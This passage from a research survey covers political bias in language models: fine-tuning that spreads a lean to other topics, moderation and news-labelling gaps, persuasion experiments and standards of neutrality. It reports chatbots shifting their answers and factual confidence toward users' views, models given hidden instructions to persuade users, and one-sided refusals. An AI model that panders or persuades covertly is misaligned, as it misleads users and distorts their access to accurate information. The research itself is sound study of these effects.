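When the researchers used a snobbish music professor instead, the results were mixed. The model trained on a preference for classical music moved slightly left on the environment and to the right on personal relationships. Graham and colleagues write on a conference poster that the models seem to adopt specific personas rather than becoming purely right-wing, and that the mechanism is still unknown.

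A set of 50 workplace questions comes closest to what a company might use. The answers read like advice from a human resources consultant who favours diversity programmes. For example, the answer about a proposal to bring everyone back to the office five days a week includes a warning that the burden falls disproportionately on carers and disabled employees. Training on this set moved the model to the left about 90% as far as training on the left-leaning economics answers did. A set of 62 practical finance questions, answered from the left or the right, had about three-quarters of the effect of the academic versions.

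Models wrote all of this material, but text written by people has a similar effect. The team trained two more versions on questions and answers published by American think tanks, one on 147 from the right and the other on 92 from the left. The first moved by −0.07 and the second by +0.11. These texts dealt openly with policy, including guns and immigration on the left-wing side, so the results show that the effect doesn't require synthetic text but are weaker evidence of how far it spreads.

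### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

To measure amplification, the researchers put five question-and-answer pairs from the training set into the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. These are the average shifts. The figures for other topics cover the ten in the earlier table.

| Slant and subject | Fine-tuning | Five examples |
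|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, new economics questions | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Right-leaning, other topics | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Left-leaning, new economics questions | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Left-leaning, other topics | +0.20 | +0.15 |

On economics, the examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other topics, the left-leaning examples had about three-quarters of the effect of left-leaning fine-tuning, while the right-leaning examples had almost none of the effect of right-leaning fine-tuning, so most of the amplification was on the right.

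Graham and colleagues suggest that developers can use such examples to predict, with little effort, which direction fine-tuning will move a model. Their figures for right-leaning material don't support this. On criminal justice, the five right-leaning examples moved the model 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning moved it 0.31 to the right, which was the right-trained economics model's largest shift.

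### Mixing in neutral examples

The researchers then repeated the training with an equal number of ordinary requests, such as programming and how-to questions. The average shift of the right-trained model fell from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained significant on only two of the ten topics, the environment and science. The left-trained model's shift fell by only half, to +0.10, and remained significant on all ten.

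Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, which counteracts right-leaning training and reinforces left-leaning training. The mixture may strengthen the lean's influence, because half of the examples were ordinary requests answered by the original GPT-4.1, which trained the model to keep behaving as it did before. Answers from another source might reduce the shift less, and the team didn't test other proportions.

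### The sports-team experiment

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested whether training a model to favour certain sports teams also shifts its politics, as training it to prefer country music might move it to the right. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 99 examples to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another copy on 98 examples to name teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

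Terry asked the original model and both fine-tuned copies to rate their support, from 0 to 9, for nine things, such as gay marriage, abortion and the Republican Party. The copies' ratings often differed from the original's but resembled each other, and the changes had no clear partisan direction. Both copies gave higher ratings to gun rights and abortion than the original did. The original rated gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while both copies sometimes gave it a 1. The original gave ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, a 5, and both copies often gave it a 0.

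Some of these answers appear to be noise rather than opinions. When Terry asked the Southern copy to explain its score of 1 for gay marriage, it sometimes defended the score, but at other times it called marriage equality a basic human right or wrote that it should have answered 9. The coastal copy's explanations were often incoherent.

### Why did music produce a direction when sports did not?

The training examples differed in how much they revealed about the speaker. Every sports example was a question about a favourite team, answered with only a name. The economics and music answers usually included reasons, which a model could use to infer the speaker's values or what type of person they were. Liking country music may also be a stronger political signal than supporting a Southern team, since Southern teams have plenty of liberal fans.

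The sports data also paired one question with nearly a hundred different answers, so the model could do well only by spreading its probability over many of them. This may explain why its political answers also became more varied. Terry suggests two other possible causes: the model learned to state opinions it would normally have declined to give, or it became less coherent in general. Any of the three would affect both copies in the same way, which is what happened.

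The studies also used different models and tests. Terry asked nine questions, each worded one way, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely ratings for each. Graham and colleagues used about 500 prompts, most of them open-ended. A small partisan difference between the two sports copies could have gone unnoticed. The model matters too, since the same economics data shifted Gemma less than GPT-4.1.

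The results are compatible if fine-tuning has two effects. It can change a model's political answers whatever the training content, as it did in both sports copies and in the balanced economics model's replies to extreme prompts. If the examples also imply a consistent outlook, it can push those answers in a particular direction. An experiment could separate the two effects by training one model on sports answers with reasons and another on musical preferences without reasons. A third model, trained on randomly chosen teams, would show how much the political answers change without any regional pattern in the training data. If the reasons matter, only the first model should develop a clear lean.

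### Fine-tuning on an organisation's own policies

An organisation that trains a model on its own guidance can change the model's political leaning without intending to. This matters little if the model only explains parental leave, but more if the organisation later uses it to summarise news, screen applicants or moderate comments.

The usual checks are unlikely to reveal the problem. The workplace dataset passed a moderation filter, and the model trained on it did as well as before on school maths problems. Reviewers who read the examples one by one might find each reasonable. The organisation should instead compare the original and fine-tuned models on political topics that the training did not cover, using matched requests from opposing sides. Training a second version on neutral answers to the same questions would also help separate the effect of the slant from the effect of fine-tuning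 itself.

Putting the relevant policy in the model's prompt is often safer than fine-tuning. In the economics experiment, five examples in the prompt produced most of the intended change in the model's answers about economics. The left-leaning examples also affected other topics, but the organisation can remove a prompt as soon as the model moves to a different task.

If fine-tuning is necessary, the evidence supports using a plain tone and mixing in ordinary requests. The form of the training material may also matter. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on factual documents about subjects such as factory farming changed the attitude a model expressed when asked directly about those subjects, but not its behaviour on other tasks. Training on a handbook that states workplace rules might therefore affect other tasks less than training on sample conversations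 that defend them, though nobody seems to have compared the two using the same policies.

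## What does a tilted model do to users and to automated decisions?

A tilted model can affect people who never talk to it. If a platform uses one to decide which posts are hateful, a laxer standard for one political side changes what everyone on the platform sees. People who do talk to a chatbot may come away with different opinions, or may get a different account of an election than a neighbour who asked the same question. There is good evidence that a model can change opinions when it is instructed to take a side, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary default lean does so.

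### Hate speech and false claims

Feng and colleagues ran an early experiment on automated decisions in 2023. They took the RoBERTa models they had trained on partisan news and Reddit forums and fine-tuned them all on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation. Only the partisan text differed between the models, so it is the likely cause of any difference in their results.

The four partisan models' overall scores on hate speech (higher is better) differed by less than two points, with the left-trained models slightly ahead. A more partisan pattern appeared when the researchers separated the posts by the group each post attacked.

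| Target of the hate speech | Left-wing news | Right-wing news | Left-wing Reddit | Right-wing Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 89.6 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The left-trained models were better at detecting attacks on Black and LGBTQ+ people, by one to two points. Feng and colleagues also conclude that right-trained models do better when the target is a dominant group, but the evidence is less consistent. For example, the model trained on right-wing Reddit forums did worst of the four at detecting attacks on men.

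When judging misinformation, the left-trained models were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from outlets such as CNN, and the right-trained models did the reverse. For example, both right-trained models accepted a false passage in which Donald Trump said crime was reaching record levels, and both left-trained models accepted a false one in which Bernie Sanders compared water prices in Flint and Burlington.

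A company today would be more likely to give a chat model written instructions than to use RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested what happens when those instructions include a persona, a short description of a person for the model to play. They had open models take the Political Compass Test under 200,000 machine-written personas. For each model, they kept 200 personas that produced answers at the far left of the test's economic scale and 200 that produced answers at the far right.

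Three of these models, playing each of their selected personas, judged 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The dataset labels all of them as hateful, so a perfect moderator would flag every one. The table gives the percentage that each model flagged.

| Target of the post | Llama 3.1 70B, left / right persona | Qwen2.5 32B, left / right persona | Llama 3.1 8B, left / right persona |
|---|---|---|---|
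| Liberals | 70 / 51 | 54 / 37 | 66 / 48 |
| Democrats | 65 / 49 | 50 / 44 | 55 / 42 |
| Republicans | 56 / 68 | 45 / 51 | 51 / 41 |
| Conservatives | 54 / 62 | 43 / 51 | 56 / 42 |

When given a left-wing or right-wing persona, the two larger models flagged more attacks on that persona's own side. The smallest model flagged more of everything with a left-wing persona. Civelli and colleagues suggest that the partisan pattern grows with model size, but this is only a guess based on three models from two families.

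Measuring overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On 10,000 examples from a general hate-speech dataset, the larger Llama model was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% with one.

The experiment shows that a political persona can bias moderation, but few companies would tell a moderation system to think like an extremist. The experiment also compares one persona with another, so it doesn't establish which way the model would err without one. Every post was hateful, so the results show which attacks a moderator misses, but not whether a tilted model would also remove ordinary conservative or liberal opinions.

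### News labels

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues tested 26 models without personas. They gave each model the headline and first paragraph of about 1,000 news articles from late 2025 and asked it to place each article on a seven-step scale from far left (−3) to far right (+3). They then compared the roughly 27,000 answers with ratings from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines the ratings of several media monitors.

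| Ground News rating | Models gave the same label | Average error, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 19.2% | 1.30 |
| Left | 42.4% | 1.00 |
| Center | 47.6% | 0.69 |
| Right | 25.5% | 1.60 |
| Far right | 2.1% | 1.88 |

The models recognised far-left articles about nine times as often as far-right ones, but the difference in average error was less dramatic. An article at either end of the scale can only be misplaced toward the center, so an average error of 1.88 steps means that the models placed far-right articles at +1.12 on average, close to "lean right". They placed far-left articles at −1.70 on average, which is also too close to the center, but by a smaller margin.

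Across all articles, the models' labels were on average 0.26 steps too far left. This shift doesn't clearly favour either side. If a company used the labels to warn readers about extreme sources, more far-right articles would go without a warning. If it used them to pick out neutral reporting, it would wrongly exclude some neutral articles as left-leaning.

The ratings may cause part of the asymmetry, because they mostly describe outlets rather than individual articles. A far-right outlet's plain report about a storm would count as far right, though no reader could tell that from the first paragraph. If the far-right outlets in the sample published more such articles than the far-left ones, even a fair model would score worse on far-right articles.

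Sakhawat and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.065 between models' economic scores on a political questionnaire and their errors on economic news. Nearly all the models fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, and with so little variation a correlation would be hard to detect. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a model labels news fairly should test its labelling directly, since its questionnaire score may not predict this.

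### Swapping the names of countries

Models can also treat countries unequally. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 scenarios about violations of international law, such as war crimes and illegal acts at sea. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that the aggressor and victim were swapped. Seven open models classified the act, rated its severity and wrote a legal defence of each side, producing 5,600 pairs of replies.

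Claude Opus 4.5 compared the replies in each pair. It scored how much they differed in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame, with 0 to 3 points for each and a maximum of 15. Any two long replies differ somewhat, so the researchers included control pairs that used fictional countries or real ones with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or political tension than about the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for the 122-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

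Much of Qwen's gap came from replies that rejected the scenario, for instance by calling the events factually wrong. In pairs about countries in conflict or tension, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected the scenario for only one of the two countries 22.3% of the time, and a larger Qwen model did so 14.2% of the time. No other model exceeded 2.8%. One-sided refusals are a separate category, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced them in 3.8% of pairs. That model had the lowest overall score partly because it often refused both versions, which is consistent but doesn't help the user.

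Both Qwen models were especially uneven in scenarios involving China. This could reflect political loyalties learned in training, but a model might also reject a scenario because it seems implausible. Small countries rarely invade large ones, and a model that has learned this will treat the two versions of a scenario differently without favouring anyone. The Qwen models' scores improved when the researchers told the models to accept the premise, which fits either explanation. A lawyer or journalist who used these models would get uneven help whichever explanation is right.

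### Models with hidden instructions to take a side

The best evidence on how tilted models affect opinion comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different models. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each person talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, or to one with no slant.

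In one task, people gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after a conversation with the model. Conservatives usually support one, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and liberals usually support the other, such as the Lacey Act (a wildlife law from 1900). Most people used the model like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was.

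On the conservative topics, the conservative model multiplied Democrats' odds of a larger shift to the right by about 2.7, compared with the neutral model. The liberal model multiplied Republicans' odds of a larger shift to the left by about 2.2. On the liberal topics, the conservative model multiplied both parties' odds of a larger shift to the right by about four, while the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one.

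In the other task, people acted as a mayor and divided a city budget among four services. They submitted a first version to the model, discussed its feedback and then made a final decision. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, for people whose model had a political slant opposite to their party's.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
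|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the direction of the model's bias, although four did not differ significantly from the changes among people who used the neutral model. Nearly half the participants asked the model for its opinion in this task, compared with about 6% in the other, so some of the change came from people following advice they had requested. People who noticed their model's bias were influenced as much as those who didn't.

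A larger and newer experiment separates the effect of instructing a model to persuade from the effect of its ordinary lean. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans to support or oppose four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they randomly assigned whether a participant talked to a model for three minutes before choosing.

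The researchers had already given 43 models political surveys, and for each topic they picked models with unusually liberal or conservative answers. Some participants talked to one of these models when it had no instruction to take a side. Others talked to one that had a hidden instruction to argue for the side that matched the model's survey answers. Another group talked to a model told to present both sides, and a final group had no conversation.

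With the hidden instruction, the models moved people's answers 10.6 percentage points further toward the chosen side than they did without it. The models persuaded people in both directions, though the conservative instruction had the larger effect. Talking to the balanced model had no detectable effect compared with having no conversation.

The two experiments had different results on whether party loyalty limits a model's influence. Fisher and colleagues found that people's views moved toward the model's even when it opposed their party. In the larger experiment, people's views moved less when the model argued against their own party. Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted no such difference and say the result needs to be repeated.

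### Models with only a default lean

The same experiment provides the most direct test of an ordinary tilt, and it found no detectable effect. When the liberal and conservative models were not told to argue, people's answers moved 0.2 points away from the model's side. The researchers stopped recruiting early because more participants were very unlikely to change this result.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a default lean has no effect. One reason is that the models may not have shown much of a lean during the conversations. Only 50% of the uninstructed conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in the surveys, compared with 60% of the instructed ones. A model that leans left on a questionnaire but discusses gun control evenly doesn't expose its user to a slanted argument. The result may therefore reflect the weak link between survey answers and conversation more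 than how people respond to slanted replies.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the study's margin of error converts to percentage points as its other results do, it runs from about −1.8 to +1.4. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which the average campaign advertisement changed vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points, depending on the election. A default lean could be as persuasive as a weaker advertisement and still go undetected.

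Other findings suggest that models can have some effect on users' views. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that American voters moved toward the Democratic presidential candidate after talking with models that nobody had told to persuade them. Those models were older, and choosing between two candidates is different from judging a policy proposal. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the neutral model moved members of both parties to the left on the topics that liberals usually support. But every participant talked to a model, so people may have liked the Lacey Act more simply because they had learned what it was.

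#### Do the changes last?

Neither Fisher and colleagues nor Aldahoul and colleagues followed up with participants. The effects of a single advertisement or news story usually fade within days or weeks, and Aldahoul and colleagues expect the same of a single conversation. But people use the same chatbot repeatedly, so a small effect could be renewed before it fades. The researchers present this as an open question. It matters more for a default lean than for a one-off attempt at persuasion, because a default lean is present in every conversation.

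### Different answers for different users

In most audits, researchers send questions through a developer interface, without any record of a user's past conversations. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on those conversations, which may reveal where someone works or how they vote. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test of this feature by researchers at Princeton University. In the four days before the 2026 midterms, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races.

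A browser extension sent ChatGPT the same kinds of questions from each person's own account. Some were about where the candidates stood or how tariffs had affected the country, and others were requests for voting advice, such as which Texas Senate candidate to choose if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the repeats showed how much two answers differ under the same setting.

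With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which is less than a tenth of a point on a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated every answer without knowing which had used memory. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise.

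An average this small can hide large changes for a few people. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The average would be roughly what the researchers found if about one answer in 36 moved this far toward the user's party and the rest stayed the same, or if every answer moved slightly.

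The researchers warn that these preliminary numbers may change. The shift toward the user's party is statistically significant only at the 5% level. It may understate personalisation, since ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off.

Chatbots seem to adapt to users much more in longer conversations. In *AI Pandering*, language models played users with different political outlooks and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Although the simulated users never stated their ideology, the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different users.

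These percentages measure how often the chatbots moved, not how far, so they aren't directly comparable with the Princeton figure. The simulated users also revealed their views over several messages, whereas the Princeton questions contained few clues to the asker's views. More worryingly, the chatbots changed how confident they sounded about factual claims. Two voters can reasonably hear different arguments about immigration policy, but the evidence on whether a vaccine is safe is the same for both.

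### Small slants and large numbers of users

The effect of scale is clearest in automated decisions, because a model's tilt can change the outcome without persuading anyone. In Civelli and colleagues' experiment, the share of attacks on Republicans that the larger Llama model flagged was 12.5 percentage points lower with a left-wing persona than with a right-wing one. On a platform with 10,000 such posts, that would leave 1,250 more online. A one-point gap, closer to those Feng and colleagues found, would still leave 100 more. A platform can check for such gaps by comparing error rates across political targets.

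The effect on elections is harder to estimate, partly because nobody knows how many people ask chatbots about them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users searched for information with them. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, estimates of how many adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the survey words the question.

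Suppose 5 million people vote in a state, and a chatbot's default lean causes one in a hundred people who consult it to switch to the party it favours. If 8% of voters consult it, 4,000 switch, and the gap between the candidates changes by 8,000 votes. If 40% do, the gap changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points, which would decide a very close race but few others. The one-in-a-hundred rate is an assumption. The null result from Aldahoul and colleagues is compatible with an effect of that size and with no effect.

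Most answers to political questions are probably not slanted enough to do this. Aldahoul and colleagues put real political questions from old ChatGPT conversations to five newer models. A panel of three LLM judges rated between 64% and 80% of each model's answers as neutral. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model, by 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. The judges often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

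A default lean pushes all users the same way, so its effects on an election add up. If personalisation through memory instead moves the answers Democrats get to the left and the answers Republicans get to the right, the effects on the vote total largely cancel out, but the two groups may end up further apart and more certain of their views. The Princeton researchers measured ChatGPT's answers but not what users thought after reading them, so it is unknown whether a shift of 0.10 standard deviations changes anyone's mind.

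## What would fair treatment of opposing stances be?

A tilt is only a fault if it departs from some standard of fairness, and people who call for fair chatbots have different standards in mind. Suppose two sides, A and B, disagree about a policy. There are at least five things a fair model might do:

- Equal quality. This is even-handedness, the standard behind paired prompts. If Q is quality, Q(request for A) = Q(request for B).
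- Equal space. When a user asks a neutral question, every side gets the same share of the reply. With *k* sides, each share is 1/*k*. The word counts of Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan can check this.
- Public support. Each side's share of the reply equals the share of the public that agrees with it.
- Evidence. Each answer to a factual question gets a weight equal to the probability that it is true, given the evidence.
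- Equal usefulness. People on both sides find the same reply about equally useful, and no other reply would serve one side better without serving the other worse.

### One question, five answers

Suppose a city is considering a night curfew for under-18s to reduce crime. Residents support it 70% to 30%, and good studies make it 90% likely that curfews don't reduce crime. A resident asks a chatbot whether the city should go ahead, and the chatbot has 200 words for arguments.

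| Standard | Words for the curfew | Words against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 100 | 100 |
| Public support | 140 | 60 |
| Evidence | 20 | 180 |

No reply can meet all three. They would agree only if the public and the evidence were both evenly divided.

Equal quality doesn't determine the split, because it applies to people who have already picked a side. It can still conflict with the evidence standard. Anthropic's judge checks for similar strength of evidence in both replies, but an honest speech for this curfew has less evidence to cite than a speech against it. The model could hide the difference only by exaggerating in one speech or holding back in the other. It would be more sensible to define equal quality as making the best honest case for each side, even if one case is weaker.

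Equal usefulness depends on how people react, so the percentages can't settle it. Suppose residents rate four drafts from 0 to 1.

| Draft | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Public support | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Evidence | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Refusal to answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The refusal treats both sides identically, but it fails because both sides prefer the equal-space draft. Among the other three, the equal-space draft has the smallest gap, so it wins. Different ratings could have produced a different winner.

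Public support is the hardest of these standards to defend as a way to divide space between arguments, because it gives the least space to the minority, whose arguments most readers are least likely to have heard. It works better for reporting opinion, as in a chatbot's statement that 70% of residents support the curfew.

### Separating facts from values

The curfew question is partly about facts (whether curfews reduce crime) and partly about values (how much freedom teenagers and parents should give up for public order). An obvious compromise is to follow the evidence on the facts and give both sides equal space on the values. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes something similar: a range of views only on legitimate trade-offs between values, with an "objective floor" beneath them.

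If a fraction *f* of the 200 words goes to the factual part, the share of the reply that favours the curfew is

0.1*f* + 0.5(1 − *f*)

If 40% of the words are about facts, the curfew's supporters get 34% of the reply, or 68 words. Their share rises to 46% if facts take up 10% of the words, and falls to 18% if facts take up 80%. Two chatbots could therefore both follow the compromise and give very different impressions, depending on how much of each reply is about crime.

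A better approach is to use the evidence to set how confidently the model states a claim, not how many words it gives each side. The reply can state in one sentence that studies mostly find no effect on crime, then divide the remaining space equally between arguments about freedom and order. This removes most of the conflict between following the evidence and giving each side equal space.

It doesn't remove all of it. Residents who support the curfew mainly because they expect less crime will see their best argument contradicted in the first sentence, and may find the reply less useful than opponents do. Somebody also has to choose which facts matter, since a curfew might leave crime unchanged and still make older residents feel safer.

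Facts and values are also hard to separate in practice. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that people's values affect which sources they trust, and that learning what a policy does can change people's values. They suspect that most disputes about facts are really about sources and interpretation. If so, supporters of the curfew may dispute the 90% figure itself.

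### False balance

False balance means presenting a weak claim as if it were as well supported as a strong one. A model creates it by giving each side of a factual question equal space, which is one reason Hagendorff objects to political neutrality. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model could state how much support or certainty each view has, but notes that models at the time struggled to do this.

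Newer models seem to avoid false balance in the clearest cases. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scored positions on climate change from 0 to 10, where 10 matches the scientific consensus. When the models knew nothing about the user, their positions scored 9.6 or higher. No system refused to answer questions about Nazism, and users sympathetic to Nazism got the same condemnation of it as neutral users. But one system took a position on climate change in only about half of its answers to sceptics, and some answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural.

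*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who were sceptical of science, and none of the models moved toward false balance. A Llama model instead used about three times as much language asserting a consensus. Whether that persuades sceptics or drives them away is a separate question. Climate change and Nazism are easy cases. A claim that is 80% likely to be true would be a harder test, because a model could sound either too certain or too doubtful.

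Besides giving false balance, a model can make the opposite mistake and treat a dispute about values as settled. One participant in the experiment by Stray and colleagues complained that Claude's reply on birthright citizenship called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". But complaints of false balance aren't reliable evidence of it. Another participant objected to a balanced reply on school vouchers because "they are wrong", although the dispute is largely about values.

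### Can one reply satisfy both sides?

Stray and colleagues define a neutral reply as one that achieves maximum equal approval. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval a reply gets from each side. They first discard every reply that another reply beats with one side without losing approval from the other. The replies that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the one with the smallest gap

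|s₁ − s₂|

The team tested this definition on 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion, deportation and student debt, using 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote a reply for each side and a balanced reply, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on an issue before rating a reply. Ratings measure agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree".

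| Reply | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual reply | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, usual reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced reply came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's usual replies were just as even on average, but both sides liked them less. Both sides' approval was only 0.06 points lower for a balanced reply than for one that agreed with them, though the drop was much larger on some issues. Approval fell by 26% among opponents of abortion and by 14% among people who wanted to move police funding to social services.

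The results suggest that equal space and equal usefulness often lead to the same reply when a dispute is about values. They don't show what happens when the evidence strongly favours one side, because the researchers chose questions about values. Stray and colleagues expect their standard to encourage accuracy, since people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. That is plausible when opponents recognise that a claim is false, but less so when both sides believe it. Stray and colleagues leave the matter to future work.

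The approval is also fairly weak, since 0.68 is below "agree". Some of the balanced reply's advantage may come from its format, which one participant praised as "short and to the point".

Other research by Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer is more favourable to neutral replies. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall reports that Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people most liked replies that favoured their own side. This may be because GPT-5.4 wrote the one-sided replies specifically to argue for a side.

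### Is political neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be fully neutral, meaning that it favours no political viewpoint over another. Jillian Fisher also led the city-budget experiment described earlier. The paper gives several reasons:

- Neutrality depends on values of its own, such as tolerance and civility.
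- The political centre is a position too, so a moderate answer takes a side.
- Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to know.
- Training data and human raters have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted reply on a particular occasion.

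The point about the centre is a good objection to models that always recommend a compromise, but it has less force against a reply that explains both sides and recommends neither. The point about values is correct, but someone who accepts tolerance as a starting value can still ask whether a model treats Democrats and Republicans alike. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some forms of neutrality may be possible on those terms.

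The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies to AI. Procedural neutrality means using a procedure that people can justify without appealing to any moral values. Neutrality of aim means not intending to favour any view of how people should live. Neutrality of effect means not making any such view more popular in practice. Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible.

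A developer can pursue neutrality of aim, but neutrality of effect would be a bad goal for a chatbot even if it were possible. Telling residents that curfews don't reduce crime will turn some of them against curfews. Stray and colleagues observe that a model that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold the most persuasive facts. Evidence that a chatbot shifts opinions therefore doesn't prove that it is unfair.

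Fisher and colleagues still think developers should try to get closer to neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Applies to | Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose useful information |
| One reply | Avoidance | The model says something related, such as what a curfew is | Users may be confused or frustrated |
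| One reply | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Replies get long, and "reasonable" is disputed |
| One reply | Output transparency | The model labels its reply as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
| One model | Uniform neutrality | The model answers everyone alike | It can't adapt to what a user needs |
| One model | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leaning | Users hear their own views repeated |
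| One model | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | The biases remain |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users get contradictory answers |

These approximate quite different things. Reflective neutrality requires a model to adjust its politics to the user, which uniform neutrality forbids. In practice, reflective neutrality would look much like sycophancy. Labels may not help much either, since noticing a model's bias didn't protect people in the city-budget experiment.

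Reasonable pluralism is the approximation models already come closest to. In a test of older models, Fisher and colleagues found that GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions. DeepSeek-R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 in about 8%. GPT-4o also graded the answers and agreed with human annotators only 75% of the time, so its own score is somewhat doubtful.

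### The case for neutrality and the case against it

Supporters of neutrality argue that people should make up their own minds, and that nobody knows for certain which political views are best. Stray and colleagues also cite three philosophers in support. John Stuart Mill thought people should hear opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". Jürgen Habermas wanted citizens to take part in politics as equals. John Rawls proposed choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's place in society. A person who didn't know whether they would support or oppose the curfew would have good reason to want a chatbot that treats both sides equally.

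There is also a practical argument for neutrality. Mediators stay neutral so that both sides will keep trusting them, and a chatbot that both sides trust gives them a common source of information. If each camp had its own chatbot, people might stop agreeing even on basic facts.

Critics reply that many users want a model that shares their opinions, that private companies have a right to express a view, and that including every side can mean including poor information. The first two are reasons to permit partisan chatbots, but they don't show that a general-purpose chatbot should be partisan. Stray and colleagues accept that AI built for advocacy has a place, but they want some widely trusted neutral models to exist alongside it.

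A deeper objection is that equal treatment helps those who are already powerful. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argues that treating unequal groups identically preserves the inequality between them. For example, if employers dominate public debate about wages, a chatbot that gives employers and workers equal space leaves the employers' advantage intact.

Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval already gives a small group as much weight as a large one, that favouring either side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about who has more power. The last two are good reasons for a chatbot not to try to correct power imbalances. The first is weaker, because the less powerful side isn't always the smaller one, and a very small group may not count as a side at all.

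### Pluralistic alignment

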